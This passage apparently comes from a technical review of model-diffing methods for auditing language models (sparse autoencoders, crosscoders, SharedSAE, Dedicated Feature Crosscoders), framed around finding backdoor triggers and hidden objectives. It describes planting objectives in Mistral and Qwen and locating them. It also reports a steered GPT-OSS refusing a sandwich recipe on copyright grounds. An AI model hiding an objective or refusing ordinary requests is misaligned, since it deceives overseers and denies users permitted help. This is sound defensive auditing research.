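The type of autoencoder also affects how many features reappear. These 96 were of the TopK type, which keeps only the k strongest features on each token (here 64) instead of penalising large strengths. An older type with a penalty had almost no features that failed to reappear, but it reproduced only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. An auditor who chose the older type would get fewer false alarms, but the dictionary would capture less of what happens in the model. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features still almost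 never reappeared after 10 billion tokens.

An auditor therefore can't simply reuse a published rate in a new audit. Both studies also compare directions, which is impossible between independently trained models, so an auditor who matches features by correlation has to measure the rate by correlation too.

### What the unstable features are

In the GPT-2 experiment, about half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable. Many unstable features respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to phrases or meanings.

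To see how much stable and unstable features contribute, they removed some stable features from the rebuilt activations, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones, which fire less often. They then ran the rest of the model on each set of altered activations. Removing the stable features worsened next-token prediction much more than removing the unstable ones, which had only a slight effect.

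This is reassuring about most unmatched features, but not all. The test measures average loss, so a feature that detects a backdoor's rare trigger could look just as unimportant. An auditor shouldn't discard a feature only because it is unstable.

Many unstable features seem to be different descriptions of the same part of a model's activation space. Suppose a model represents a group of related concepts in a plane within that space. One autoencoder might cover the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions from the two autoencoders are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the six features has a match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets cover the same plane.

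Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They created 80 features whose directions were spread over the whole space and 20 whose directions lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Li and colleagues had found much the same with neurons in 2015.

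However, the shared subspace in GPT-2 is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A new concept could lie inside such a large subspace without changing it, so finding the same subspace in two models does not rule out a new feature.

### Measuring the noise floor

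The noise floor is the share of features that fail to match when nothing has changed. An auditor can measure it by training a second autoencoder on the reference model and matching its features with those of the first. This control should use the same texts, dictionary size, training length and matching rule as the real comparison. If 25% of 16,384 features fail to match in the control and 35% fail to match between the new model and the reference, the excess is about 1,600 features, but they are mixed in with about 4,100 that would have been unmatched anyway.

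More seeds can help to separate them. With five autoencoders on each model, the auditor could keep only the features from one of the new model's dictionaries that reappear in its other four and have no partner in any of the reference's five. If the two models were identical and a feature reappeared with probability p in each run, it would pass with probability

p⁴ × (1 − p)⁵

This is at most about 0.2% for any p. At most about 34 of 16,384 features would therefore pass by chance, or about 270 of 131,072, which is few enough to test by steering.

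The filter also removes real findings. A new feature that appears in 75% of runs would reappear in all four of the other dictionaries only about a third of the time. Rare features are especially likely to be removed, since the unstable features in GPT-2 fired less than half as often as the stable ones. An auditor worried about a backdoor may do better to require only two or three reappearances and accept a longer list.

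The seed control does not account for harmless differences between independently trained models, such as the small gap between Wang and colleagues' two copies of Pythia. The auditor can estimate these differences by again comparing two trusted models.

For each feature that remains, the auditor can check whether a few of the reference's features together predict when it fires, much as Li and colleagues predicted neurons in one network from a few in another. For example, a feature for praise of the user's writing might be predictable from one for flattery and one for essays. The reference would then already have the information, though not as a single feature. As with stitches, the auditor should test the prediction on texts where cues that usually occur together appear separately.

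## One feature dictionary shared by several models

Two separately trained dictionaries differ even when they describe the same model, so any match between the dictionaries of two different models contains noise from both. Training one dictionary on both models removes the matching step. Each feature then has a direction in each model, and the two directions are meant to represent the same concept. Lindsey and colleagues note that grouping separate features after training might give the same result in theory, but randomness in training makes this difficult in practice. A shared dictionary also saves labour, because someone has to describe each feature only once.

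### The standard crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths from both models' activations. For a token with activation a in the reference and b in the new model, the strengths are

f = ReLU(Ea + Gb + c)

where the matrices E and G are the two encoders, c is an offset, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Suppose the reference contributes 3 to a flattery feature, the new model contributes 2, and the offset is −1. The feature's strength is 4, and the crosscoder uses that value to rebuild both activations:

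a ≈ f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … and b ≈ f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

Here p and q are a feature's directions in the reference and the new model (each sum also has a constant offset). The two models can have different widths because each has its own directions. If â and b̂ are the rebuilt activations, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

where λ sets how heavily the last term penalises active features. The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, so a feature with length 1 in both models costs as much as two features that each have length 1 in one model. Joining the two directions into one long vector and penalising its length would cost only √2, or about 1.41. That would reward the crosscoder for merging features that belong to different models. Many later crosscoders drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features on each token.

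After training, the lengths indicate which model uses a feature. If p is close to zero and q is not, the feature helps reconstruct only the new model's activations. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the million features fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and the rest were shared. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. Crosscoders are also biased towards shared features, and later versions try to correct this bias.

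### Universal autoencoders and SPARC

A crosscoder needs every model's activations to compute a feature's strength, so an auditor can't use it to examine one model by itself. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate encoder for each model. Each training step picks one model at random, computes feature strengths from that model's activations alone, and uses the strongest features to reconstruct every model's activations. The loss is the sum of all the reconstruction errors, so training mainly favors features that help reconstruct several models' activations.

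Researchers trained a shared dictionary of 6,144 features on three image models. More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models, and few fired in only one. Some of the features exclusive to one model made sense given how it was trained. For example, several that fired only in DINOv2 responded to lines converging on a vanishing point or to tilted views, which fits DINOv2's training on different views of the same picture.

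Only 23% to 38% of the shared dictionary's features, depending on the model, had a counterpart in a dictionary trained on that model alone, even with a lenient cosine threshold of 0.5. Different random seeds probably explain part of this. Thasarathan and colleagues add that joint training favours concepts that all the models represent well, while a separate dictionary can also capture concepts peculiar to one model. An auditor who trains jointly could therefore miss the concept they are looking for.

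*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the encoders to select the same features for the same picture, which the previous method does not. It adds up each feature's strengths across all the encoders and uses the k features with the highest totals for every model, though each model keeps its own strengths. It also trains each model's strengths to rebuild the other models' activations.

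To test whether a feature means the same thing in each model, the study compared the picture labels of the 50 test items that activated it most strongly in each one. The overlap averaged 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.26 when features were selected separately for each model and 0.22 for a universal autoencoder. But the selection rule accounts for part of the 0.80. For any item, a feature is set to zero in every model unless its total strength across the models is high enough to be selected, so every model's top 50 comes from the same pool of items.

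### SharedSAE

Ognev and colleagues adapted this approach to four language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Their dictionary, SharedSAE, has 32,768 features and keeps 128 active on each token. It differs from SPARC in how it selects features, prepares each encoder to work alone, and translates feature strengths between models.

**Normalised selection.** In the following example, the new model has much larger activations than the reference, and the dictionary can keep only one feature.

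| Feature | Strength in reference | Strength in new model | Raw total | Normalised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 5 | 80 | 85 | 0.38 + 0.80 = 1.18 |
| Apologies | 12 | 60 | 72 | 0.92 + 0.60 = 1.52 |

The raw total selects flattery, the new model's strongest feature, and the reference has almost no influence. SharedSAE divides each model's list of strengths by its length as a vector (13 for the reference and 100 for the new model), after which apologies have the highest total. In a trial without this normalisation, Gemma supplied 93% of the total and Llama and OLMo almost nothing. With it, each model supplied about a quarter. SPARC rescales every activation to length 1 at the start, which discards its size. SharedSAE normalises only for the selection and passes the original strengths to the decoders.

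**Training on one model's selection.** On about half of the training steps, SharedSAE selects features from the normalised total. On the rest, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all four. Ognev and colleagues left out these single-model steps in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment. Gemma's reconstruction score when it selected features alone was then 0.16, compared with 0.73 when the steps were included.

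**Cross-reconstruction.** To translate from model m to model n, SharedSAE multiplies m's strengths by the ratio of the two lists' lengths, ‖zₙ‖/‖zₘ‖. The decoder for n then rebuilds n's activation from the selected features. With the relative error E(x, x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖², the full loss is

(average of E(xₘ, x̂ₘ) over models) + (average of E(xₙ, x̂ₘ→ₙ) over ordered pairs)

plus a small term that revives features that have stopped firing. Removing the second average hardly changed how well each model's strengths rebuilt its own activations. But the share of variance they explained in another model fell from 0.60 to 0.04.

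The table compares the finished dictionary with the alternatives, all trained on the same texts. "Joint" means that all four models select the features together, and "solo" means that each model selects its own. The correlation measures how well a feature's strengths agree between models, and the table shows the median across features.

| Method | Variance explained, joint | Variance explained, solo | Correlation, joint | Correlation, solo |
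|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | – | 0.831 | – | 0.428 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Universal autoencoder | – | 0.760 | – | 0.000 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – | – | – |

With solo selection, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as the separate autoencoders, and its correlation is 1.8 times theirs. That correlation slightly exceeds the 0.770 that Ognev and colleagues got by matching two autoencoders trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds. The crosscoder's low average comes mostly from Gemma, where it explained 0.233 of the variance.

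An earlier checkpoint of SharedSAE also did better than an affine stitch, which is the best linear map fitted directly between two models. On average, one model's strengths explained 0.73 of the variance in another model's activations, compared with 0.61 for the stitch. The comparison somewhat favours SharedSAE, because its translation used the true length of the target model's list of strengths.

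### Joint selection creates agreement

SPARC has the highest correlation in the table under joint selection and a correlation of zero under solo selection. The joint figure is misleading because a shared selection produces correlation by itself. Suppose a joint rule selects a feature on a fraction p of tokens. On those tokens, each model's strength has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the two models' strengths are completely unrelated. On all other tokens both strengths are zero. The correlation over all tokens is then

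r = (1 − p)μ² / ((1 − p)μ² + σ²)

If the rule selects the feature on one token in 100, with a mean strength of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the shared zeros alone produce an r of 0.80. A fair test of whether two models share a feature therefore has to select each model's features independently of the other model.

Although SPARC scores zero under that test, its models select many of the same features. On a typical token, all four models share 49 of their 128 selected features, compared with 59 for SharedSAE and about 3 expected by chance. The difference lies in the rarer features. With solo selection, Gemma uses only 7,719 of SPARC's features, while OLMo uses 31,097. Correlations between Gemma and the other models cover only this small, heavily used core, and their medians are 0.74 to 0.77. The other three pairs also include thousands of features that seldom fire, and their medians are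 zero. An auditor looking for rare concepts, such as a backdoor's trigger, needs the models to agree on these seldom-firing features.

Differences in training time may exaggerate the gap. The correlations for SPARC come from a version trained for 8 passes over the data, and the correlations for the universal autoencoder come from a version trained for 32. SharedSAE trained for up to 62. Longer training improved SPARC's solo reconstruction from 0.565 to 0.613.

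Solo selection still leaves some circularity, because SharedSAE's training includes solo steps and rewards feature strengths that predict the other models' activations. An encoder could learn to produce such strengths from a different cue that happens to occur in the same texts, as a stitch can. Ognev and colleagues offer some evidence against this. On Wikipedia, which the dictionary wasn't trained on, the solo correlation was still 0.72. They also labelled 90 features separately from each model's strongest examples, and the four labels described the same concept for 88 of them. They had chosen most of these features partly for their high correlation, so the rate of agreement across the whole dictionary is probably lower.

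The models agree less on what a feature does. When the researchers steered each model with the same feature and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most, two models' lists typically overlapped by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with zero for mismatched features. This score understates the agreement because it doesn't count translations as matches. For example, a geology feature promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Still, a shared feature is better evidence that two models detect the same thing than that they respond to it in the same way.

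### Attaching a new model to a finished dictionary

SharedSAE can add a new model without changing what it learned about the original ones. Ognev and colleagues freeze the original encoders and decoders and train only a new encoder and decoder. The original models select the features on half of the training steps, and the new model selects them on the other half. The existing feature descriptions should then apply to the new model too.

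| New model | How it differs from the original models | Variance explained, relative to its own autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four in turn | Left out of the original training | 98% on average |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Further training of one of the originals | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | Another developer | 101% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Mostly a different kind of attention layer | 97% |

The comparison autoencoders had less training than those in the earlier table, which helps to explain the figures above 100%. Measured against the fully trained autoencoders, the four left-out models average about 95%. The correlation between their features and those of the original models was 0.785, the same as when the four were included from the start. Removing the solo steps hurt here too, lowering the variance explained in Qwen3.5 when it selected its own features from 0.78 to 0.35.

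However, calling such a dictionary "already labelled" overstates how good its labels are. Ognev and colleagues scored labels for 100 of the features on how clearly each label identified its feature in each model. Only 11% of the scores reached their threshold of 0.9, compared with 4% to 10% for separate autoencoders.

Good reconstruction is also less reassuring in an audit than in labelling. The new encoder and decoder can both adapt, so feature 812 might partly represent a concept specific to the new model while keeping its old description. Ognev and colleagues tried the method only on ordinary models, so nobody knows how often it would hide a planted concept this way.

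### Searching what the reference can't reconstruct

To prevent this, an auditor can compute the strengths from the reference alone and fit only a decoder D for the new model. The decoder then has to rebuild the new model's activation b from the reference's features, and the part it can't rebuild is

r = b − Df

apart from a constant offset. If the new model has a concept with no counterpart among the reference's features, it should appear in r. The auditor could train a second sparse autoencoder on r and read its features as a list of candidates.

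Wu and Che tried this with a dictionary trained on four reference models. They planted three harmless objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, neither of which had been used to train the dictionary. They then trained a second autoencoder on r and ranked its features by how much more strongly they fired in answers that showed the objective than in answers that did not. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds for each model). On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary autoencoder and 9th with a crosscoder.

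The ranking required answers in which the objective was already visible, so the experiment shows that the method can locate the cause of a known oddity, but not that it can find an unknown oddity. The second autoencoder also trained only on these answers and on matched controls, while its competitors trained on 400 million tokens. This difference in training data may explain part of its lead.

Without such a contrast, the auditor has to search all of r, and r is large even for models with no known fault.

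| New model | Models behind the dictionary | Variance left in r |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Three other language models | about 34% |
| Mistral 7B | Four other language models | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four other language models | 73% |
| CLIP (images) | Three other image models | 50% to 52% |

The Gemma figure follows from Ognev and colleagues' results for a decoder-only attachment, and the next two come from Wu and Che. The last comes from Zhu and Luo's *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Zhu and Luo also trained a linear map from CLIP into the frozen encoder. Adding a private dictionary for CLIP raised the variance explained from about half to 83%, which means that a sparse dictionary could describe much of r. An auditor would find many features in r, most of them probably harmless.

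Some of r does not come from differences between the models. The dictionary missed 73% of Qwen's variance when Qwen was left out, but it still missed 53% when Qwen was one of the four models used to build it, so leaving Qwen out accounts for only about 20 percentage points. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that a dictionary recovers the most common features in its training text first and adds rarer ones as it grows. A rare concept that both models have could therefore be missing from the dictionary, end up in r and look new. The auditor can check a candidate by training a probe for it directly on the reference's activations.

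The opposite error occurs when D can approximate a new concept by combining old ones. For example, D could reconstruct most of a feature for praise of the user's writing from the reference's flattery and essay features, leaving little of it in r. A model that pursues a new aim using only familiar concepts might leave almost nothing in r.

One control would be to attach a second trusted model to the same dictionary, using the same texts and settings, and set aside whatever appears in both its r and the new model's r. This would remove concepts that are common among models but missing from the dictionary, though it would leave the new model's harmless peculiarities. No study covered here has tested whether this would shorten the list enough to find a hidden objective without a hint.

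## Finding features that only the new model has

A crosscoder trained on both models should directly identify the features that only the new model has, but its training favors shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature lowers the reconstruction error in both models, while an exclusive feature lowers it in only one. Suppose that representing a concept lowers a model's error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, and an exclusive feature lowers it by 2. Real dictionaries have room for far fewer features than the models have concepts, so training fills them mostly with shared features.

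A dictionary can include an exclusive feature because that feature covers several concepts at once. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, the exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many fired across unrelated contexts. The same thing happened with artificial data when a dictionary of 1,024 features had to cover 700 true features. When a dictionary of 4,096 features had to cover only 450 true features, the exclusive features fired no more often than the shared ones.

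To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts. Each reserved feature has the same direction in both models, and its penalty is only 10% to 20% of the usual one, so it can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. Most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning, usually related to using tools or acting as a chatbot. But using the same direction in both models makes sense only if they have the same axes, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do.

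The two models also had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, and the readable ones fired in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of these features represent the same concept, which the two models use slightly differently. For example, a refusal feature might fire only on the refusal in the base model, but also on the user's request in the fine-tuned one. A single list of strengths can't fit both patterns, so the crosscoder may learn two exclusive features, one for each model. In artificial data, the crosscoder did learn such pairs for concepts that rarely fired in both models at once.

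### Features that only look exclusive

The usual measure of exclusivity is the relative decoder norm. If a feature has direction p in the reference and q in the new model, it is

R = ‖q‖ / (‖p‖ + ‖q‖)

R is 1 for a feature that helps rebuild only the new model's activations, 0 for one that helps rebuild only the reference model's, and 0.5 for one whose directions are equally long in both models.

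Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that R can be 1 for a concept that both models have. They attribute this error to the standard crosscoder's penalty on feature strengths (an L1 penalty), which can cause it in two ways.

**Complete shrinkage.** Suppose a concept adds an amount s to a model's activation whenever it is present, and the crosscoder rebuilds an amount t. The error plus the penalty is

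(s − t)² + λt

This is lowest at t = s − λ/2, or at t = 0 if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a concept that adds 5 in the new model and 0.8 in the reference is rebuilt as 4 in the new model and 0 in the reference. R is then 1, although the reference has the concept at about a sixth of its strength in the new model.

**Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder may represent a shared concept with one feature for the new model and one or more others for the reference, because training penalizes one shared feature as much as two exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues found pairs of exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

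Their check, latent scaling, takes a supposedly exclusive feature and asks how much of its direction q appears in the reference's activations a when the feature fires. The best multiple β minimises the sum of ‖βfq − a‖² over all tokens, which gives

β = Σ f (q · a) / (‖q‖² Σ f²)

They compute the same number for the new model's activations and divide the other model's number by it. A ratio near 0 means that only the new model has the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.8/5, or 0.16. To find the cause, they repeat the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder missed, where shrinkage leaves the concept, and on the part that it rebuilt, where decoupling leaves it.

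Minder and colleagues applied this check to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They first trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, which labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of these failed. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens and does not penalize a direction's length. Splitting a concept into two exclusive features then takes up two of the limited places instead of the one that a shared feature would need, so splitting has no advantage. Most of the features that this second crosscoder labelled as exclusive passed the check.

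They also tested whether the exclusive features matter for behaviour. They added the chat model's features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the next-token predictions were from the chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the most extreme norms closed 50% of the gap in the first few words of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, features with more extreme norms did no better than the rest. All of the BatchTopK features together closed only 59% of the gap over full answers, which means the dictionary missed much of the difference between the models.

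BatchTopK therefore removes many false alarms, but probably not the bias towards shared features, because an exclusive feature still takes up one of the limited active slots while helping to reconstruct only one model's activations. It also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different contexts, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Latent scaling can't be applied directly to independently trained models, because q is a direction in the new model's activation space and has no meaning in the reference model's. An auditor would need a probe instead.

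### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken deal with the bias by reserving places for exclusive features. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, or DFC, divides the dictionary into three partitions before training: P for the reference alone, Q for the new model alone, and S for shared features. Training minimises

‖a − Σ fᵢpᵢ‖² + ‖b − Σ fᵢqᵢ‖² + 0.03 × L

where the first sum covers the features in P and S, the second covers those in Q and S, and L is a term that revives features that have stopped firing. The new model's activations alone determine the strengths of the features in Q, and the reference's alone determine those in P. Both models contribute to the strengths in S.

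In a standard crosscoder, a feature for praise of the user's writing might also help slightly in reconstructing the reference's activations. Training would then give it a direction in the reference and gradually broaden it into a feature for flattery. In a DFC, a feature in Q has no direction in the reference, so the error in reconstructing the reference's activations can't influence it.

The main comparisons used 131,072 features, with 5% (about 6,550) in each model's exclusive partition. The DFC explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder.

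The drawback is that R is exactly 1 for every feature in Q, however common the concept is, so it no longer measures exclusivity. Training will also tend to fill those 6,550 places even if the models hardly differ. A DFC trained on two models known to be nearly the same would show how many readable "exclusive" features appear anyway, but Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report such a control.

**A test with known concepts.** They tested the method on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and gave each of two artificial models 51 concepts that the other lacked. They then applied a random affine map to the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. They trained each kind of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as found if some feature's direction had a cosine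 similarity above 0.8 with it.

The DFC found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with reserved shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as in a real audit. All three learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. However, the DFC usually produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

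The comparison was unfair to the method with reserved shared features, because those features must have the same direction in both models and the random map had given every shared concept a different direction in each. The standard crosscoder is the fairer comparison. The artificial data also made the task easier for every method, because a single affine map relates all the shared concepts exactly, which isn't true of real models.

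**Checking the shared partition.** The exclusive partitions are of little use unless the shared features match real concepts across the two models. To test this on real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour that other researchers' method had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each one, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged those features' directions in Qwen3-8B, giving closer features more weight. Steering Qwen with the averaged directions produced much the same three behaviours as in Llama. None of the original directions was close to any single feature (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the dictionary had not simply stored them.

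### The exclusivity score

Real models don't come with a list of their true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed another way to judge whether a feature is exclusive. Their exclusivity score uses a stitch, which they train separately from the crosscoder:

1. Use the stitch to map the feature's direction from its own model into the other one.
2. Steer each model with its version of the direction, at ten strengths, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
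3. Ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the feature's effect did not carry over at all. The researchers first removed features that had stopped firing or that had no clear description or no clear effect in the model they came from. In the comparison of Llama with Qwen, the scores of the DFC's exclusive features were concentrated at 5. The standard crosscoder's most exclusive features had fewer scores of 5 and many more of 1. For shared features, the two methods gave almost identical scores.

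However, a feature also scores 5 if both models have the concept but the stitch fails to map it. Chen and colleagues' direction for answering in Greek would probably have scored close to 5, even though both Gemma models have such a direction.

One of Jiralerspong and Bricken's own examples seems to have the same problem. A feature for floating islands made Llama describe a floating resort with a floating restaurant. The mapped direction made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user", and the feature scored 5. The mapped direction seems to have disrupted Qwen, so its answer is weak evidence about whether it has a concept of floating islands. A random sample of features with the top score includes Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. Both models very likely have all of these concepts.

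The formula for mapping a direction may add to the problem. A stitch adds the same constant to every activation. A steering direction is a change in activation, so the constant should cancel out, but the published formula adds it anyway. If the experiments used this formula, every feature would have pushed the receiving model partly the same way, whatever the feature meant. In three of the five published examples, Qwen's answers do drift into repetition about "the user".

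Low scores can be unreliable too. A feature for legal language scored 1, meaning fully shared, because both models began to repeat the word "problem" when they were already producing mostly nonsense.

An auditor can check a high score by looking for the concept in the other model directly. For hiking trails, they could average the other model's activations on texts about trails, subtract its average on other texts, and steer with the difference. If steering makes the model write about trails, the model has the concept and the high score came from a failure of the stitch. The auditor should also report how many shared features score 5, as a rough estimate of how often the stitch fails.

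### What the two comparisons found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each comparison produced thousands of exclusive features, too many to read. Claude described each and flagged those that might involve harm, such as deception, censorship or violence. The researchers then looked through the flagged features and tested some by steering.

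| Features exclusive to | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still firing | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| With a clear description | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as main findings | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The flagging step partly reintroduces a weakness of ordinary testing, because it depends on a list of concerns written beforehand. It would probably drop a feature that served a hidden objective if the feature's description sounded harmless, such as recommending a particular dessert.

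**Llama and Qwen.** The main feature that only Qwen has concerns alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refuses to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. With the feature turned down, it describes the protests, the use of the military against them and reports of civilian casualties. With the feature turned up, it defends the government's actions as maintaining stability. Claude's description of the feature, based on the texts where it fires, mentions human rights issues and the persecution of activists, but only steering revealed how the feature affects Qwen's stance.

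Three narrower features concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. When the researchers amplified the Hong Kong feature and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen responded with a statement of loyalty to the principle of "patriots administering Hong Kong".

The feature exclusive to Llama concerns American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally lists Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Setting the feature to half its natural maximum makes Llama list the United States as a leader in every category.

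To measure these effects, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered both models on 30 prompts about China for the CCP feature and 30 about the United States for the American feature, and Claude rated the answers. Turning up the American feature steadily raised Llama's ratings for exceptionalism, while Qwen's stayed at the lowest possible value. Turning the CCP feature up or down had the expected effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama. The answers stayed coherent. The results are convincing for the model that has each feature. The lack of effect in the other model is weaker evidence, because an exclusive feature has no direction there. The researchers must have used a direction translated from the first model, and the translation may have failed for the same reasons as in the exclusivity score.

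They also asked about other countries, to check that the features weren't about propaganda or national pride in general. Llama answered "Describe Italy" with praise of the United States only when the feature was set to five times its natural maximum, and "Describe India" required ten times. Steering that strong can force a topic into any answer, so this is weak evidence of what the feature does at normal strength.

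**GPT-OSS and DeepSeek.** One feature exclusive to GPT-OSS controls refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers weakened it, the model attempted song lyrics and book passages that it normally declines to reproduce, but it mostly invented the text, including some supposed Taylor Swift lyrics, and its answers became much less coherent. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. A second feature makes the model call itself ChatGPT, but it works reliably only at strengths that also make the model incoherent.

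The DeepSeek model has its own CCP feature, which works much like Qwen's. DeepSeek built the model by further training a Qwen3 model of the same size, so this is not an independent confirmation.

All these features had the top exclusivity score. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political ones from earlier research on topics that language models refuse to discuss, but they had not known about the copyright refusals. The copyright feature is therefore the best evidence that a DFC can reveal something nobody was looking for. It is a modest example, since anyone who asked GPT-OSS for song lyrics would have noticed the refusals, but an auditor would have had to think of asking.

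### How often the features reappear

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the DFC for Llama and Qwen five times, using three random seeds at a partition size of 5% and one run each at 1% and 3%. The table lists the three seeds separately from the total of five runs.

| Feature | Three seeds at 5% | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
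| Chinese lending | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Five others, such as Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 3 each | 1 of 5 each |

The three-seed column shows the effect of chance alone. The five-run column reflects both chance and partition size, so a feature may be missing from the 1% run because other features filled the small partition or simply by chance. The results suggest that small partitions find the broad differences and larger ones add narrower features, but one run at each smaller size isn't enough to establish this.

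The counts also depend on what qualifies as the same feature. The second seed's CCP feature fires on authoritarian governments in general, particularly communist ones, and the 3% run's version also covers North Korea. Counting only features specific to China would give fewer than five.

A standard crosscoder, trained once, found a broad feature of this kind but none of the narrower Chinese ones. The broad feature ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who read only the 1,310 most extreme features, the number in the DFC's 1% partition, would have missed it.

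If a feature has a two-in-three chance of appearing in each run, it will appear in at least one of three runs 96% of the time. Each run took about a day on one high-end graphics processor, so repeating it is a small burden compared with missing a serious difference. However, each additional run also produces its own false alarms.

### An exclusive representation is not an exclusive concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most features in the exclusive partitions reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. Many have near-duplicates in the other model's exclusive partition. For example, both Llama's and Qwen's partitions contain features for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found similar pairs of matching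 exclusive features, and Jiralerspong and Bricken had the same problem when they tried the DFC on a base model and its fine-tuned version.

An auditor could remove many of these duplicates with little effort by correlating the activations of the new model's exclusive features with those of the reference model's exclusive features, then setting aside the pairs that activate on the same tokens. The main political features would probably remain, because Jiralerspong and Bricken found no CCP alignment feature among Llama's exclusive features and no American exceptionalism feature among Qwen's.

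A feature that survives still shows less than its name suggests. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They do not claim that Llama is unaware of the CCP's positions. An exclusive feature could mean any of the following:

- **The reference lacks the concept.** This is what an auditor hopes an exclusive feature means, but for a capable reference and an ordinary concept it is the least likely explanation.
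- **The reference represents it differently.** It might combine several features, such as one for China, one for governments and one for praise.
- **The reference has the concept but uses it differently.** Llama may recognise a statement as the party's view without ever adopting that view as its own.

A probe can help rule out the first explanation. If a probe trained on the reference model's activations can tell the party's view from other views in texts without obvious cues such as the word "Beijing", then the reference model represents the distinction. Steering and ordinary questioning help test the third by showing whether the concept changes what each model does. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it an open problem to show that exclusive features reflect different computation rather than just a different way of representing the same information.

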